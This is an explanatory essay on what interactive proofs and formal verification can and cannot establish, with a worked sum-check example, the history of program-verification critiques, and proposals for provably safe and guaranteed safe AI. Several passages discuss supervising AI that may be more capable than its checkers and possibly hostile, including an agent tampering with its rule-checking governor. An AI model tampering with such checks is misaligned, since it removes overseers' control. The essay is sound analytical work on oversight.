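# Why interactive proofs cannot certify informal, empirical or value-laden claims

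## What an interactive proof establishes

An interactive proof is an exchange of messages in which a powerful party, the prover, tries to convince a weaker party, the verifier, that a precisely stated claim is true. The verifier does not trust the prover and could not work out the answer alone. It asks the prover questions, some chosen at random, and checks the replies against one another. Computer scientists introduced the idea in 1985, and it is now a standard tool of cryptography and of complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems.

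Interactive proofs interest people who study the supervision of advanced AI because AI systems may become more capable than the people who must check their conclusions. Those people would then be in roughly the verifier's position, weaker than the party making the claim and unsure of its honesty. How much the theory can help them depends on what kinds of claims an interactive proof can be about.

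### Languages, provers and verifiers

Each claim in an interactive proof is that some string of symbols belongs to a *language*, which in this field means any precisely defined set of strings. One example is the set of all pairs made of a logical formula and the number of ways to make it true. The pair "x1 and (x2 or x3); 3" belongs to that set, but the same formula paired with 4 does not. Babai and Moran (1988) remark in *Arthur-Merlin Games* that any theorem can be thought of as a claim of this form.

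The prover and the verifier both see the string. The verifier may flip coins and must finish in polynomial time, so its running time may grow like the square or cube of the string's length but not exponentially. The definition puts no limit on the prover's computing power. After some rounds of messages, the verifier accepts or rejects. The exchange counts as an interactive proof system for a language if it meets two conditions.

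- Completeness: when the string is in the language, a prover who follows the protocol gets the verifier to accept with probability at least 2/3.
- Soundness: when the string is not in the language, the verifier accepts with probability at most 1/3, whatever the prover does.

Both probabilities are taken over coin flips and do not depend on how often provers lie or how clever they are. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989) conclude in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* that the verifier need only trust the randomness of its own coin tosses, without trusting the prover or knowing its program. They also note that the definition concerns only "yes" answers, so when a string is outside the language, nobody has to convince the verifier of this. A rejection means that the prover failed to convince the verifier, which is weaker than a proof that the string is outside the language.

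An error probability of 1/3 would be useless in practice, but the verifier can reduce it by repeating the protocol with fresh random coins and taking the majority result. After three runs, the majority still has a 7 in 27 chance of being wrong, about 26 percent. After a thousand runs, the chance is below one in 10²⁴. Because the error falls exponentially with the number of runs, the choice of 2/3 and 1/3 is only a convention.

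### From a classroom to IP = PSPACE

In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985) began with three requirements for any procedure for proving theorems. It should be possible to prove a true theorem, impossible to prove a false one, and easy to check a proof, however long the prover needed to find it. The complexity class NP already met these requirements for proofs that can be "written down in a book". They wanted to capture proofs that a lecturer explains in class, where listeners can interrupt at the points that trouble them. The lecturer has to answer only the questions that come up, while a written proof has to answer every possible question in advance.

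In their first example, the prover claims that one number is not a square modulo another. Suppose the claim is that 3 is not a square modulo 7, meaning that no square number leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7. The nonzero squares modulo 7 are 1, 2 and 4. The verifier secretly picks one of these at random and flips a coin. On heads it sends the square itself, and on tails it sends three times the square, modulo 7. Tripling turns 1, 2 and 4 into 3, 6 and 5, none of which is a square, so a prover who can recognise squares can always tell how the coin landed. If the prover had instead claimed falsely that 2 is not a square, the verifier would double the square on tails. Doubling gives 2, 4 and 1, the same three numbers, so even the most intelligent prover could only guess, and would answer n such questions correctly with probability 1 in 2ⁿ. Anyone can check the claim directly when the modulus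 is 7, but nobody knows a fast way to do so when the modulus has several hundred digits and its factors are unknown, so the interaction is useful there.

László Babai independently developed a similar idea in the same year. In his version, the verifier is King Arthur, who has limited time, and the prover is the wizard Merlin, who has unlimited computing power and whom Arthur does not trust. Merlin sees every coin that Arthur flips. Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser proved soon afterwards that the same languages have proofs whether or not the coin flips are secret, although one would expect the loss of secrecy to weaken the verifier.

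How much the verifier could learn in this way remained unclear for four years. A prover can prove that a solution exists by showing it, but proving that no solution exists is harder. *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* (Babai, 1990) illustrates this with a fable. Merlin sees at once that no pairing of 150 knights with 150 ladies will satisfy everybody, and he has servants carry in all 150! possible pairings with the fault marked in each, which would take longer than Arthur is willing to wait. This particular problem has a short proof of impossibility, but many others have no known short proof. Babai had thought it plausible that interactive proofs could not, in general, handle claims that no solution exists.

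On 13 December 1989, Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan announced by e-mail a protocol with which a prover can convince a verifier of how many solutions a problem has. The number may be zero, so the protocol can also prove that a problem has no solution. Thirteen days later Adi Shamir announced the full answer, which complexity theorists write as IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems that have interactive proofs, and PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory (polynomial in the length of the question), however long it takes. PSPACE includes many questions about games, such as whether the first player can force a win within a given number of moves. A computer can explore the lines of play one after another and reuse the same memory for each, but this may take longer than the age of the universe.

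Shamir (1992), in *IP = PSPACE*, proved that the two classes are equal. A prover who knows the answer to a problem in PSPACE can therefore convince a verifier who has only polynomial time. It had been known for some years that a single prover, even with unlimited computing power, cannot do this for problems outside PSPACE. Two provers who cannot communicate with each other can prove claims well beyond PSPACE, as Babai also reports, but these are still claims that a string belongs to a language.

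The theory has since found engineering uses. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) traces how these results led to zk-SNARKs, short cryptographic proofs with which one computer can show another that it has carried out a computation correctly. *Sum-check*, a simplified form of the protocol for counting solutions, is one of the survey's main topics and is simple enough to run by hand.

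### The sum-check protocol on a small formula

Suppose the prover claims that the formula "x1 and (x2 or x3)" has 3 satisfying assignments, meaning that 3 of the 8 ways to set the variables to true or false make it true. A verifier could write out all eight cases. A formula with 300 variables would have 2³⁰⁰ cases, too many to write out, but the steps below would be the same, with 300 rounds instead of three.

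Both parties first turn the formula into a polynomial. They write 1 for true and 0 for false, replace "a and b" by the product ab, and replace "a or b" by a + b − ab. The result is

g(x1, x2, x3) = x1(x2 + x3 − x2x3).

This polynomial equals 1 wherever the formula is true and 0 wherever it is false, so the number of satisfying assignments is the sum of g over the eight combinations of 0 and 1. The parties do all their arithmetic modulo 101, which doesn't change the count because it is at most 8.

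In round 1 the prover replaces x1 with a variable X and adds up g over the four settings of x2 and x3. The bracket takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the sum is 3X, and the prover sends that polynomial. The verifier confirms that its values at X = 0 and X = 1 add up to the claimed total (0 + 3 = 3), but cannot yet tell whether 3X is the right polynomial. It draws a random number from 0 to 100, here 17, and computes 3 × 17 = 51. The prover must now defend the claim that g, with x1 fixed at 17, sums to 51 over the settings of x2 and x3.

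Round 2 repeats the procedure with x2 as the variable X. The polynomial is 17X for x3 = 0 and 17 for x3 = 1. The prover sends their sum, 17(X + 1). Its values at 0 and 1 are 17 and 34, which add up to 51 as required. The verifier draws 5 and computes 17 × 6 = 102, which is 1 modulo 101.

In round 3 only x3 has no value yet, and the prover sends 17(5 + X − 5X), which simplifies to 17(5 − 4X). Its values at 0 and 1 are 85 and 17, which add up to 102, again 1 modulo 101. The verifier draws 40, where the polynomial equals 17(5 − 160) = −2635, or 92 modulo 101.

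No variables remain, so the verifier can substitute 17, 5 and 40 into the original polynomial without further help. The result is 17(5 + 40 − 200) = −2635, which is 92 modulo 101. The two numbers agree, so the verifier accepts.

A prover who claims 4 satisfying assignments can pass every check but the last. In round 1 it needs a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 4. The values of the true polynomial, 3X, add up to 3, so the prover must send a false polynomial and then defend a false value in the next round. The table compares one such prover with the honest one, using the same random points for both.

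| Step | Honest prover, claiming 3 | Lying prover, claiming 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1, random point 17 | sends 3X, value 51 | sends 4X, value 68 |
| Round 2, random point 5 | sends 17(X + 1), value 1 | sends 68X, value 37 |
| Round 3, random point 40 | sends 17(5 − 4X), value 92 | sends 37X, value 66 |
| Verifier's own value of g(17, 5, 40) | 92: accepts | 92: rejects |

A lying prover can still pass by luck. Each polynomial here is linear (the verifier rejects anything of higher degree), and two different linear polynomials agree at no more than one of the 101 points. In the first round, 4X and 3X agree at 0. If the verifier had drawn 0, the false polynomial would have given a true value, and the prover could have answered honestly from then on. The lucky point is 34 in the second round and 97 in the third. Since each of the three rounds has at most one lucky point, a false claim passes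 with probability at most 3/101, just under 3 percent.

Babai bounds the probability of accepting a false claim by nk/N for a formula of length n with k variables, where the random points come from a pool of N numbers. The verifier can make this probability arbitrarily small by using a prime larger than 101 or by repeating the protocol. An honest prover always passes sum-check, so the verifier can reject after one failed run. Ten runs of the small example bring the probability of error below one in a quadrillion.

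Soundness limits how often a false claim passes, which is different from how often a claim that has passed is false. Suppose the error is about 3 percent and a prover makes a thousand claims about different formulas, only one of which is true. The true claim passes, but about 29 of the 999 false ones may pass too. A verifier who doesn't know how often the prover makes false claims needs an error so small that almost no false claims would pass even if the prover made very many, and sum-check can provide that.

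Completeness requires more computation than soundness because the honest prover has to compute the sums. For a formula with 300 variables, no known method is fast enough in general, so even an advanced machine acting as the prover may be unable to compute them. In that case the verifier learns nothing, but it isn't fooled either.

The whole argument depends on the verifier's own calculation at the end, because every earlier check only compares the prover's statements with one another. The verifier does this calculation at the point (17, 5, 40), where the variables are neither true nor false. *Lecture 4*, a set of Georgetown University slides on sum-check, states that, in general, the verifier must be able to obtain the polynomial's value at whatever point it draws. Here it can, because it has the written formula and can translate "and" and "or" into arithmetic. A black box that only answered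 yes or no to settings of true and false could not supply a value at x1 = 17, and IP = PSPACE can fail when all parties rely on such a box. This limitation matters for any proposal to use human judgement as the box.

### What the verifier has learned

At the end of the exchange, the verifier has excellent grounds to believe that "x1 and (x2 or x3)" has three satisfying assignments. The messages provide no evidence about anything else, including whether the formula describes something anybody cares about.

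The general guarantee is just as narrow. When a verifier accepts a string x after a protocol for a language L, either x is in L or the verifier's coin tosses had an outcome whose probability was small and known. Somebody chose L and wrote x before the first message. The guarantee takes both as given, so it would be equally strong if L were of no interest or if x described the matter in hand poorly.

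Suppose an engineer wants to know how many configurations of a plant's cooling system work. She lets x1 stand for "the pump is running", x2 for "valve A is open" and x3 for "valve B is open", and writes down the formula above. Sum-check will confirm that three of the eight configurations satisfy it. There are three separate gaps between that result and a decision to run the plant.

One gap is between the informal claim and its formal statement. The engineer may have been told that the cooling works when the pump is running and "one valve or the other" is open. If that meant at least one valve, her formula is right. If it meant exactly one, because two open valves cause the pressure to drop, the correct count is 2 and the protocol has certified the answer to a different question. A formal statement that means what its informal original meant is *faithful*. Sum-check cannot test faithfulness,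 since its only inputs are the formula and the number. Goldwasser and colleagues conceded something similar about their own subject in 1985, when they wrote that intuition must be formalised, yet no formalisation can entirely capture an intuitive notion, exactly because the notion is intuitive. They had in mind computation and proof, which are much clearer notions than "safe" and "harmful". Faithful formal statements are possible, and mathematicians write them every day, but the confidence that a statement is faithful has to come from outside the protocol.

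The engineer also has to worry about whether the model matches the physical system. Even if the formula perfectly captures what she was told, it treats a valve as either open or shut, and the real valve may be stuck halfway. The pump may be running while a pipe is blocked. A *world model* is a mathematical description of a physical or social system, relative to which somebody proves a guarantee. The proof covers the plant only to the extent that the plant behaves like the model. Giving the prover more computing power does not help, because somebody has to take measurements at the plant to get the missing information.

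Finally, facts alone do not settle what should be done. Suppose the formula is faithful and the plant behaves exactly as modelled. Running it with a single open valve may save money but leave less margin if that valve fails, with the neighbours bearing most of the risk. Whether to run it that way depends on how much weight the savings and the risk to the neighbours ought to have. If the engineer writes those weights into the problem as numbers, "this configuration has the highest score" becomes a formal claim that a prover could help to establish. But that proof would not be evidence that the weights are right.

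Different claims involve different numbers of these gaps. A conjecture in number theory involves only the gap between the informal claim and the formal statement, which is often easy to close. A forecast of how a new alloy will behave also involves the gap between the model and the actual metal. Advice on whether to build with the alloy involves all three. An argument that closes one gap for one kind of claim therefore leaves the others open. Much of the disagreement about what AI systems could one day prove to people arises because the disputants have different gaps in mind.

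### Proof assistants and the trusted base

Most formal verification today relies on *proof assistants*, programs that check formal proofs without any conversation between prover and verifier. In Lean, one of the most widely used, a user writes definitions in a language with exact rules, then a statement that uses those definitions, then a proof. A comparatively small part of the program, the kernel, checks that each step of the proof follows from earlier ones under the rules. The check is the same whether a mathematician wrote the proof or an AI system found it after millions of failed attempts.

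In the terms used above, this is an interactive proof with one message and no coins. Babai describes NP as the class of languages with efficient formal proofs of membership, and IP as the class with efficient proofs by overwhelming statistical evidence. Lean checks formal proofs, so it has no soundness error of the 3/101 kind, but somebody must write out the whole argument. The three gaps apply to Lean as they do to sum-check. When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions and the axioms. Proving that a system meets a *specification*, a formal statement of what the system is required to do, does not make the specification more faithful.

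Anyone who relies on a Lean proof or an interactive proof assumes that certain parts of the checking process are correct. These parts make up the *trusted base*, and if any of them fails, the result can't be relied on. For Lean, the trusted base includes the rules of the logic, the kernel and the hardware it runs on. For an interactive proof, it includes the verifier's program, hardware and source of randomness.

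The prover must not be able to predict the verifier's coin tosses. Suppose the lying prover in the example, who claims 4 satisfying assignments, knows in advance that the verifier will draw 17. It sends 25 + 55X. The values at 0 and 1 are 25 and 80, which add up to 105, or 4 modulo 101, so the first check succeeds. At 17 the polynomial equals 960, or 51 modulo 101, which is also the value of the honest polynomial. The prover can then tell the truth for the rest of the exchange, and the verifier is certain to accept the false count. Babai and Moran therefore insist that the verifier toss the coins. They point out that this makes such a proof awkward to pass on, because a third party who was not there has to believe that the tosses were random.

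The two authors also ranked the ways a long proof can go wrong. They judged an undetected hardware failure highly unlikely, a software error quite possible, and an oversight somewhere in a long human proof very likely. They compared these with a randomised test that declares a 300-digit number prime after a thousand trials. A composite number would pass with probability below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which is less than the chance of a cosmic ray flipping a critical bit. At that level, the soundness error is no longer the main source of doubt. If the verifier's code has one chance in a thousand of containing a serious bug, its user has roughly the same chance of relying on a broken check, and another thousand trials will not reduce that risk. The formal statement is also part of the trusted base whenever people use the result to decide something, and nobody has a bound like 3/101 for the chance that they wrote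 down the wrong statement.

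## The case that proof ends at the formal statement

Software engineers faced the problem of the wrong formal statement decades before anyone proposed to check the conclusions of advanced AI. In the 1970s, many computer scientists put their hopes in *program verification*, the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. Three critiques of it, published between 1979 and 1988, contain most of what a sceptic could say today about interactive proofs. They reach similar conclusions from different premises, some of which hold up better today than others.

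### Proofs as social processes

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) starts from how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. Somebody explains a new proof to colleagues, who retell it in their own terms, use the theorem in other work and connect it with results they already trust. This process exposes errors, sometimes slowly. One published proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before another mathematician found the flaw. The paper argues that this social process, rather than formal logic, justifies confidence in mathematics. It also argues that nothing similar can happen to the verification of a program, because a verification consists of many pages of shallow substitutions that nobody wants to read or can reuse. It concludes that verification is bound to fail, since it cannot affect anyone's confidence in software.

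W. D. Maurer, a verification researcher, replied in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979), a set of letters to the same journal. He compared a verifier with a compiler, the program that translates a programmer's code into machine instructions. People trust compilers without reading their output. Proof assistants have largely proved him right, since users can examine and test the checker over many years instead of reading each proof it accepts. The critics had also predicted that no real-life program would ever pass an automatic verifier. But in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), Smith, himself a critic of verification, reported correctness proofs for small operating systems and compilers.

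The 1979 article also makes a shorter argument that has lasted better. The requirement for a program is informal and the program is formal, so somebody must translate one into the other, and that step must itself be informal. A proof cannot cover the step, because a proof can only begin from a formal statement. De Millo and colleagues called this a "fundamental logical objection", although they added that they themselves, as antiformalists, did not mind informal steps. Joshua Turner, who worked at an insurance company, added in his letter that a verifier needs the specification in machine-readable form, and that writing it is a kind of programming, open to the usual programming errors. A successful verification therefore shows that two encodings agree, but both may differ from what the customer had in mind.

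Maurer divided the correctness of software into two questions, whether the program meets its specification and whether the specification is what the users wanted. He conceded that proof can answer only the first. A verified program might send a cheque for $0.00 because its specification didn't forbid it. But he insisted that both questions need an answer, so even with a perfect specification, someone must still prove that the program meets it.

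It is hard to say how much trouble comes from wrong specifications and how much from bugs. Richard Hill, another correspondent, cited a survey of 69 data-processing organisations, which spent 48 percent of their staff hours on maintaining and enhancing software. Enhancements for users took 40 percent of that time, while emergency fixes and routine debugging took 17 percent. Hill read this as evidence that wrong specifications cause more work than bugs. The figures only partly support this, since an enhancement may meet a new request rather than correct an old misunderstanding.

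De Millo and colleagues also objected that agreement between a program and its specification is good evidence only if people derived the two independently, and that in practice designers revise each in light of the other. This objection matters more now, because if a single AI system writes both the formal statement and the proof, they may not be independent at all.

### Correctness relative to a model

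On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people who met to assess the threat doubted the report, partly because the system was new and Khrushchev was in New York. The station had detected its own radar signals reflected from the risen moon, which the designers had not foreseen. Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher, told this story at a symposium on accidental nuclear war and argued that a proof of correctness would not have prevented the alarm. His reasons can be set out in four premises.

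1. A computer system works from a model of its subject, such as a model of what missiles look like on radar.
2. Every model leaves things out. A model that left nothing out would be too complicated to use.
3. The system acts in the world itself, which includes whatever the model leaves out.
4. A proof of correctness relates the program to the model. No theory covers the relation between the model and the world.

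People can prove a program correct and still not be sure that it will do what they intend. Smith gives the example of a traffic light that detects vehicles by their metal. A bicycle contains too little iron for the light to detect, so the cyclist waits. The controller may respond exactly as specified to every signal from its detector, but proving that would not make the light detect the bicycle.

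Smith also asked whose intention a correct program is supposed to carry out. In his example, the people want peace, the President takes that to mean a strong defence, and the Defense Department takes a strong defence to mean nuclear weapons. The weapons' designers ask for systems to monitor radar, and eventually a technician writes a program that responds to the difference between a two-volt and a four-volt signal. A proof about that program covers only how it responds to voltages, not the factual assumptions or the judgements about what is worth having that were made in earlier steps.

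Peter Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, reads Smith as concluding that rigorous verification is impossible because a design rests on a model, and he finds that conclusion too drastic. He is right that the premises do not support it. But they do support the weaker claim that a proof does not test how well the model fits the world, which is all Smith needs to answer his question about the early-warning system. The fourth premise is easier to attack. Engineers have no general theory of how models fit the world, but they do have measurements, trials and safety margins. Smith allows for this himself when he describes a robot arm that reaches for a wheel on a conveyor belt and uses its sensors to check how good its model was. He adds that such learning requires a system that can recover from its mistakes, which a system that launches missiles may not be able to do.

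### Programs as causes

The philosopher Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, went further and claimed that the guarantee verifiers wanted was "not even a theoretical possibility". The logician Jon Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, reports how three critics, Bevier, Young and a different Smith, summarized Fetzer's argument. Fetzer accepted their summary, provided that its first line was read as describing his opponents' aim.

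1. The purpose of program verification is to guarantee, by mathematics, how a program will perform.
2. Such a guarantee is possible for an algorithm, which is an abstract object that no machine can execute. It is not possible for a program that a machine can execute.
3. People therefore have little to gain and much to lose by seeking such guarantees.

Fetzer defends the second line by arguing that a running computer is a complicated physical system of causes and effects, which people can know only through experience, and that knowledge from experience is never certain. Tony Hoare, one of the founders of program verification, had taken the opposing view, writing that all the consequences of executing a program can in principle be deduced from its text.

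In *Fetzer*, a short message to a mailing list, Ladkin (2019) refutes the claim that program verification is always impossible. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification. If the specification is a logical truth, which holds whatever happens, then any real program on any real machine provably meets it. But such a specification rules nothing out, so it doesn't help anyone decide whether to run the program. The more a specification rules out about physical events, the more a proof that a program meets it has to assume about the machine.

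Bevier and his co-authors argued instead that the gap between a physical logic gate and its mathematical description is very small, and that anyone who thinks it fatal must also deny that physics can use mathematics. Barwise warned both sides against mistaking a model for the thing it models, which he called the Fallacy of Identification. People usually can't prove that a model matches the physical machine, but they can have good evidence that it does, and they have better evidence for computers than for most things because they built them. On this view, verification is a branch of applied mathematics, with the same strengths and weaknesses as the rest.

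Barwise's reply seems to me, on the merits, to be the strongest, and it leaves Fetzer with half of his case.

Nobody can have a certain guarantee about a physical machine. Evidence short of certainty is still useful, and people rely on it for bridges and medicines. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson (2025) notes that programmers routinely assume that the hardware and the compiler work. He thinks every such assumption "needs to be addressed somehow, though not necessarily by formal verification".

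Fetzer's doubt also applies to checking ordinary theorems. When Lean accepts a proof in number theory, a physical machine has printed a message, and when a mathematician accepts one, a fallible brain has followed the steps. So the doubt does not separate programs from theorems as sharply as he wanted. In practice, how serious it is depends on how well people understand the physical system involved. They understand logic gates very well and patients or economies much less well, so for most of what an advanced AI might say about the world, Smith's worry about the model is more serious than Fetzer's about the machine.

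### From programs to agents

Jilk (2016) extended the sceptical case to AI agents in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*. The paper contains a theorem and an informal argument, which support different conclusions.

The theorem concerns an agent that repeatedly receives an input and chooses an action. A set of rules sorts every possible history of inputs and actions into good and bad. Jilk requires that some histories be bad and that an agent with a good history always have a good action available. Verifying an agent means establishing that, from any good history, it always chooses a good action. He proves that no automated procedure can correctly determine this for every agent.

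The theorem still allows a person to prove that one particular agent obeys the rules, which is easy if the agent never does anything and the rules permit that. It also allows an interactive proof about one agent, since the prover does not have to decide the question for all agents. Jilk himself describes a "deontological governor", a separate component that checks each proposed action and replaces any that the rules forbid. A computer must be able to apply these rules, and they must stop the agent from tampering with the governor, but the designers would not have to verify the governor again each time the agent learned something.

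Jilk's informal argument starts from the fact that such rules describe actions, while people care about outcomes. The designers need a model of the world to know which movements of a machine's motors lead to good outcomes. Physics and chemistry are incomplete, and chaotic effects limit prediction even where the laws are known. An agent that deals with people would also require models from psychology and sociology, which are much less successful. For the rule "never kill a human", any list of killing methods the designers write will be incomplete. If they instead forbid the agent to cause a death, they have to say what counts as a cause.

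He also shows how a proof can seem to solve this problem when it doesn't. Suppose an agent contains a component meant to report whether the agent will choose a good or a bad action. The designers can easily build the component to always report "good" and prove that it does, but the rest of the agent may still do anything. More serious designs verify the logic an agent uses to choose its goals but not how it interprets its sensors or carries out its plans, so Jilk objects that these proofs cover only the agent's intentions.

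He concludes that people should stop speaking of certainty about the outcomes of general AI. He allows that verification can be useful in narrow, regulated settings and may give some confidence elsewhere. But his demand for a complete model of the world is stricter than engineering practice. A bridge designer sets an upper limit on the load without predicting every lorry. Recent disputes over provably safe AI are largely about whether similar limits can replace complete models.

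### Limits inside formal systems

Jilk's theorem is one of several results on what formal methods cannot do even with purely formal questions. These results concern a different problem from the one the sceptics raise, though people often cite them in the sceptics' support.

Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system with mechanically checkable rules and enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Adding one of those statements as an axiom gives a stronger system, which has unprovable truths of its own.

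Henry Rice showed in 1953 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The best-known example is whether a program halts, which Alan Turing had already proved no procedure can decide for every program. The question is still easy to answer for many individual programs.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that for every sound formal system there is a threshold such that the system cannot prove that any particular string's complexity exceeds it, although the complexity of all but finitely many strings does.

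Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, applies Chaitin's idea to AI. He encodes an input, the system's output and a formal policy as one string x. He shows that, for large enough n, no fixed formal system can prove the statement "x complies with the policy, and the complexity of x is greater than n". If it could, a short program could search through all proofs until it found one of such a statement, and then print x. That program would be a short description of x, which contradicts the claim that the complexity of x is greater than n.

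Hasan concludes from this that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases of high complexity, but the theorem does not support that conclusion. Suppose the policy is that a car must not exceed 30 kilometres an hour, the input is a camera image full of random noise, and the output is a speed of 25. The string describing this case is highly complex because of the noise, but the proof of compliance only has to compare 25 with 30. The system cannot prove that the string is complex, but driving safely does not require knowing that. Hasan also recommends that each output carry its own proof of compliance, which is possible only if such proofs exist.

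Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once. They call a system *accurate* if it never gives a false answer, though it may decline to answer, and *trusted* if people assume that it is accurate. A *human-level* system can solve every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

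The proof constructs a program, D, around the AI system, A. D receives another program, P, and a supposed record of A's reasoning about P. If the record is genuine and ends with the verdict that P always halts, D runs P and returns a different output from P's. Otherwise D stops at once. If A is accurate, D always halts, because it only runs programs that A has correctly approved. But if A ever approved D, somebody could give D its own code and the record of that approval, and D's output would then have to differ from itself. So A can never approve D, although people who trust A can prove in a few lines that D always halts.

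These people have an advantage only because they assume that A is accurate. A could prove that the program halts if A is accurate, and they add the premise that it is. The two authors also point out that their result is about worst cases, and that a system could fail on such examples while solving a vast number of interesting problems. They mention that safety objectives can be hard to state formally, and treat this as a difficulty beyond the ones they prove.

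Smith's argument would hold even if none of these limits existed and every true formal statement had a one-page proof that a machine could find in a second. The designers at Thule could still have had a flawless proof about a model with no moon in it. Gödel's and Rice's theorems don't apply to the engineer's formula for her cooling system, because anyone can check all its cases, but it may still be the wrong formula.

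The limits that Gödel and Rice proved matter little for interactive proofs, because IP = PSPACE and algorithms can decide every problem in PSPACE given enough time. A better protocol would not answer the sceptics, because their objection is about choices people make before the protocol begins.

### The value of proofs that stop short of the world

Formal proof is still useful. Smith himself called verification an important new technology and objected mainly to its name. Leslie Lamport had defended verification in the 1979 letters, but in a later comment on his *Letter to the Editor* he wrote that De Millo and colleagues had made excellent observations. He complained that they had offered a choice between engineering with no verification and a version of verification that only its most naive supporters believed in, although he admitted there had been quite a few of those.

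A partial formalisation can be valuable even when most of the problem stays informal. One of Smith's examples is a program that administers drugs. Its designers have to model how fast a patient absorbs them, which may depend on weight, body surface, age and sex, and the model may be wrong. The designers could still prove, without relying on that model, that the program never orders a dose above a fixed ceiling. Doctors would still have to choose the ceiling and technicians would still have to test the pump, but nobody would need to search the code for a mistake that could make it order more than the ceiling.

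How much such proofs reduce failures in practice is an empirical question. In their response to the letters, De Millo and colleagues complained that there was no objective evidence that verification worked as well as ordinary testing. They also worried that a proof could make designers careless. The designers of Euclid, a programming language meant for verification, made no special provision for run-time errors because they expected every program to be verified. A proof is a poor reason to remove a safeguard against events that the proof does not cover. The 1960 meeting was such a safeguard, because the people in it knew that Khrushchev was in New York.

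## The case for modelling the world and proving safety within the model

The sceptics showed that a proof covers only what somebody has written down formally. Some AI researchers accept this and conclude that people should write down much more, including how machines affect their surroundings and which effects count as harmful. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) give the boldest version of this view in *Provably safe systems*, arguing that mathematical proof is the only reliable way to control AI systems that may be more intelligent than people and hostile to them.

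### Proof as a condition of operation

Tegmark and Omohundro start from the fact that a small program, such as Lean's kernel, can check a proof regardless of who wrote it. Finding the proof can take enormous effort, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with their length. The checker for Metamath, one of the older proof systems, is 300 lines of Python, short enough for people to read and test. Even a hostile superintelligence cannot get a false theorem past a correct checker, so Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI systems write programs and proofs, but never the checker. Most of the sceptics could accept this part of the argument.

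The next step is more doubtful. Tegmark and Omohundro hold that people can model physical, digital and social systems precisely as formal systems, and then define limits on what may happen in them. They point out that set theory can encode mainstream physics, engineering and economics, but it can encode a wrong theory of the economy just as easily as a right one. They recognise part of this difficulty, since their list of unsolved problems includes bounding the error when a computation stands in for a physical system.

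Finally, they would build the checker into machines. A drone, a DNA synthesiser or a chip that runs AI programs would operate only after secure hardware had checked a proof that the requested action met a formal specification. They call this a *provable contract*. One of their examples is a terrorist group that designs a virus with AI, has a laboratory synthesise the DNA and spreads the virus with drones. The chips would not run an uncertified design program, the synthesiser would not make the DNA without a proof of safety, and the drones would not take off. If somebody tampered with a device, its sensors would detect this and it would erase its cryptographic keys.

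People would still write the specifications, with help from AI. Tegmark and Omohundro postpone the question of how to specify "don't drive humanity extinct" and suggest starting with easier requirements, for example, that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials.

They appeal to Gödel's completeness theorem (not his incompleteness theorem) to show that no other path is safe. If a statement is true in every structure that satisfies certain axioms, it can be proved from those axioms. They argue that, because computers have only finitely many states, a safety property without a proof must have some way of failing, which a powerful AI may find.

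This works for a computer that the axioms describe completely, but it is weaker for objects in the world. Suppose the axioms about a lock leave out what it is made of. Then "Nobody can force this lock" has no proof, even if the actual lock is too strong to force, because the axioms also fit a lock made of tin. It is more dangerous if the axioms wrongly describe a tin lock as steel, because there may then be a valid proof that nobody can force it.

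The theorem also concerns whether a proof exists, not whether anyone has found one. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that a system might be provably safe even if nobody has written the proof, but they reply that people would then have to rely on evidence, which a clever adversary can fake.

### The three parts of Guaranteed Safe AI

A year later, Tegmark and Omohundro joined fifteen other researchers in a more careful proposal. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a family of approaches in which an AI system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee. This may be a proof that the system always meets its specification, or an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't. Each approach needs three parts, and the paper ranks possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide.

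| Part | What it must supply | A weak version | A strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | What would happen if the AI system gave a certain output | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can read | A model with a proof that it soundly simplifies the laws of physics |
| Safety specification | Which effects are acceptable | The intuitions of a group of human judges | A formal statement of everything people might want, in all contexts |
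| Verifier | Assurance that the AI system meets the specification, relative to the model | Improvised tests | A proven bound on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to check |

The world model lets the verifier check claims about outcomes. Without one, engineers can prove only how a system's outputs depend on its inputs, as with Smith's traffic light. Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, but not the whole world, and to err on the side of caution where feasible.

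They handle uncertainty in two ways. The first is to use many models, each weighted by how well the data support it. Suppose engineers want to bound the probability that a self-driving car hits somebody on a wet road. They give 90 percent of the weight to a model in which rain lengthens the braking distance slightly and 10 percent to one in which it lengthens it a lot. If the verifier bounds the probability of a collision at 0.1 percent in the first model and 2 percent in the second, the combined bound is 0.29 percent. That bound depends on the weights being accurate and on one of the models being close to the truth. The designers at Thule could have averaged over a hundred models of the sky and still had a false alarm if every model left out the moon.

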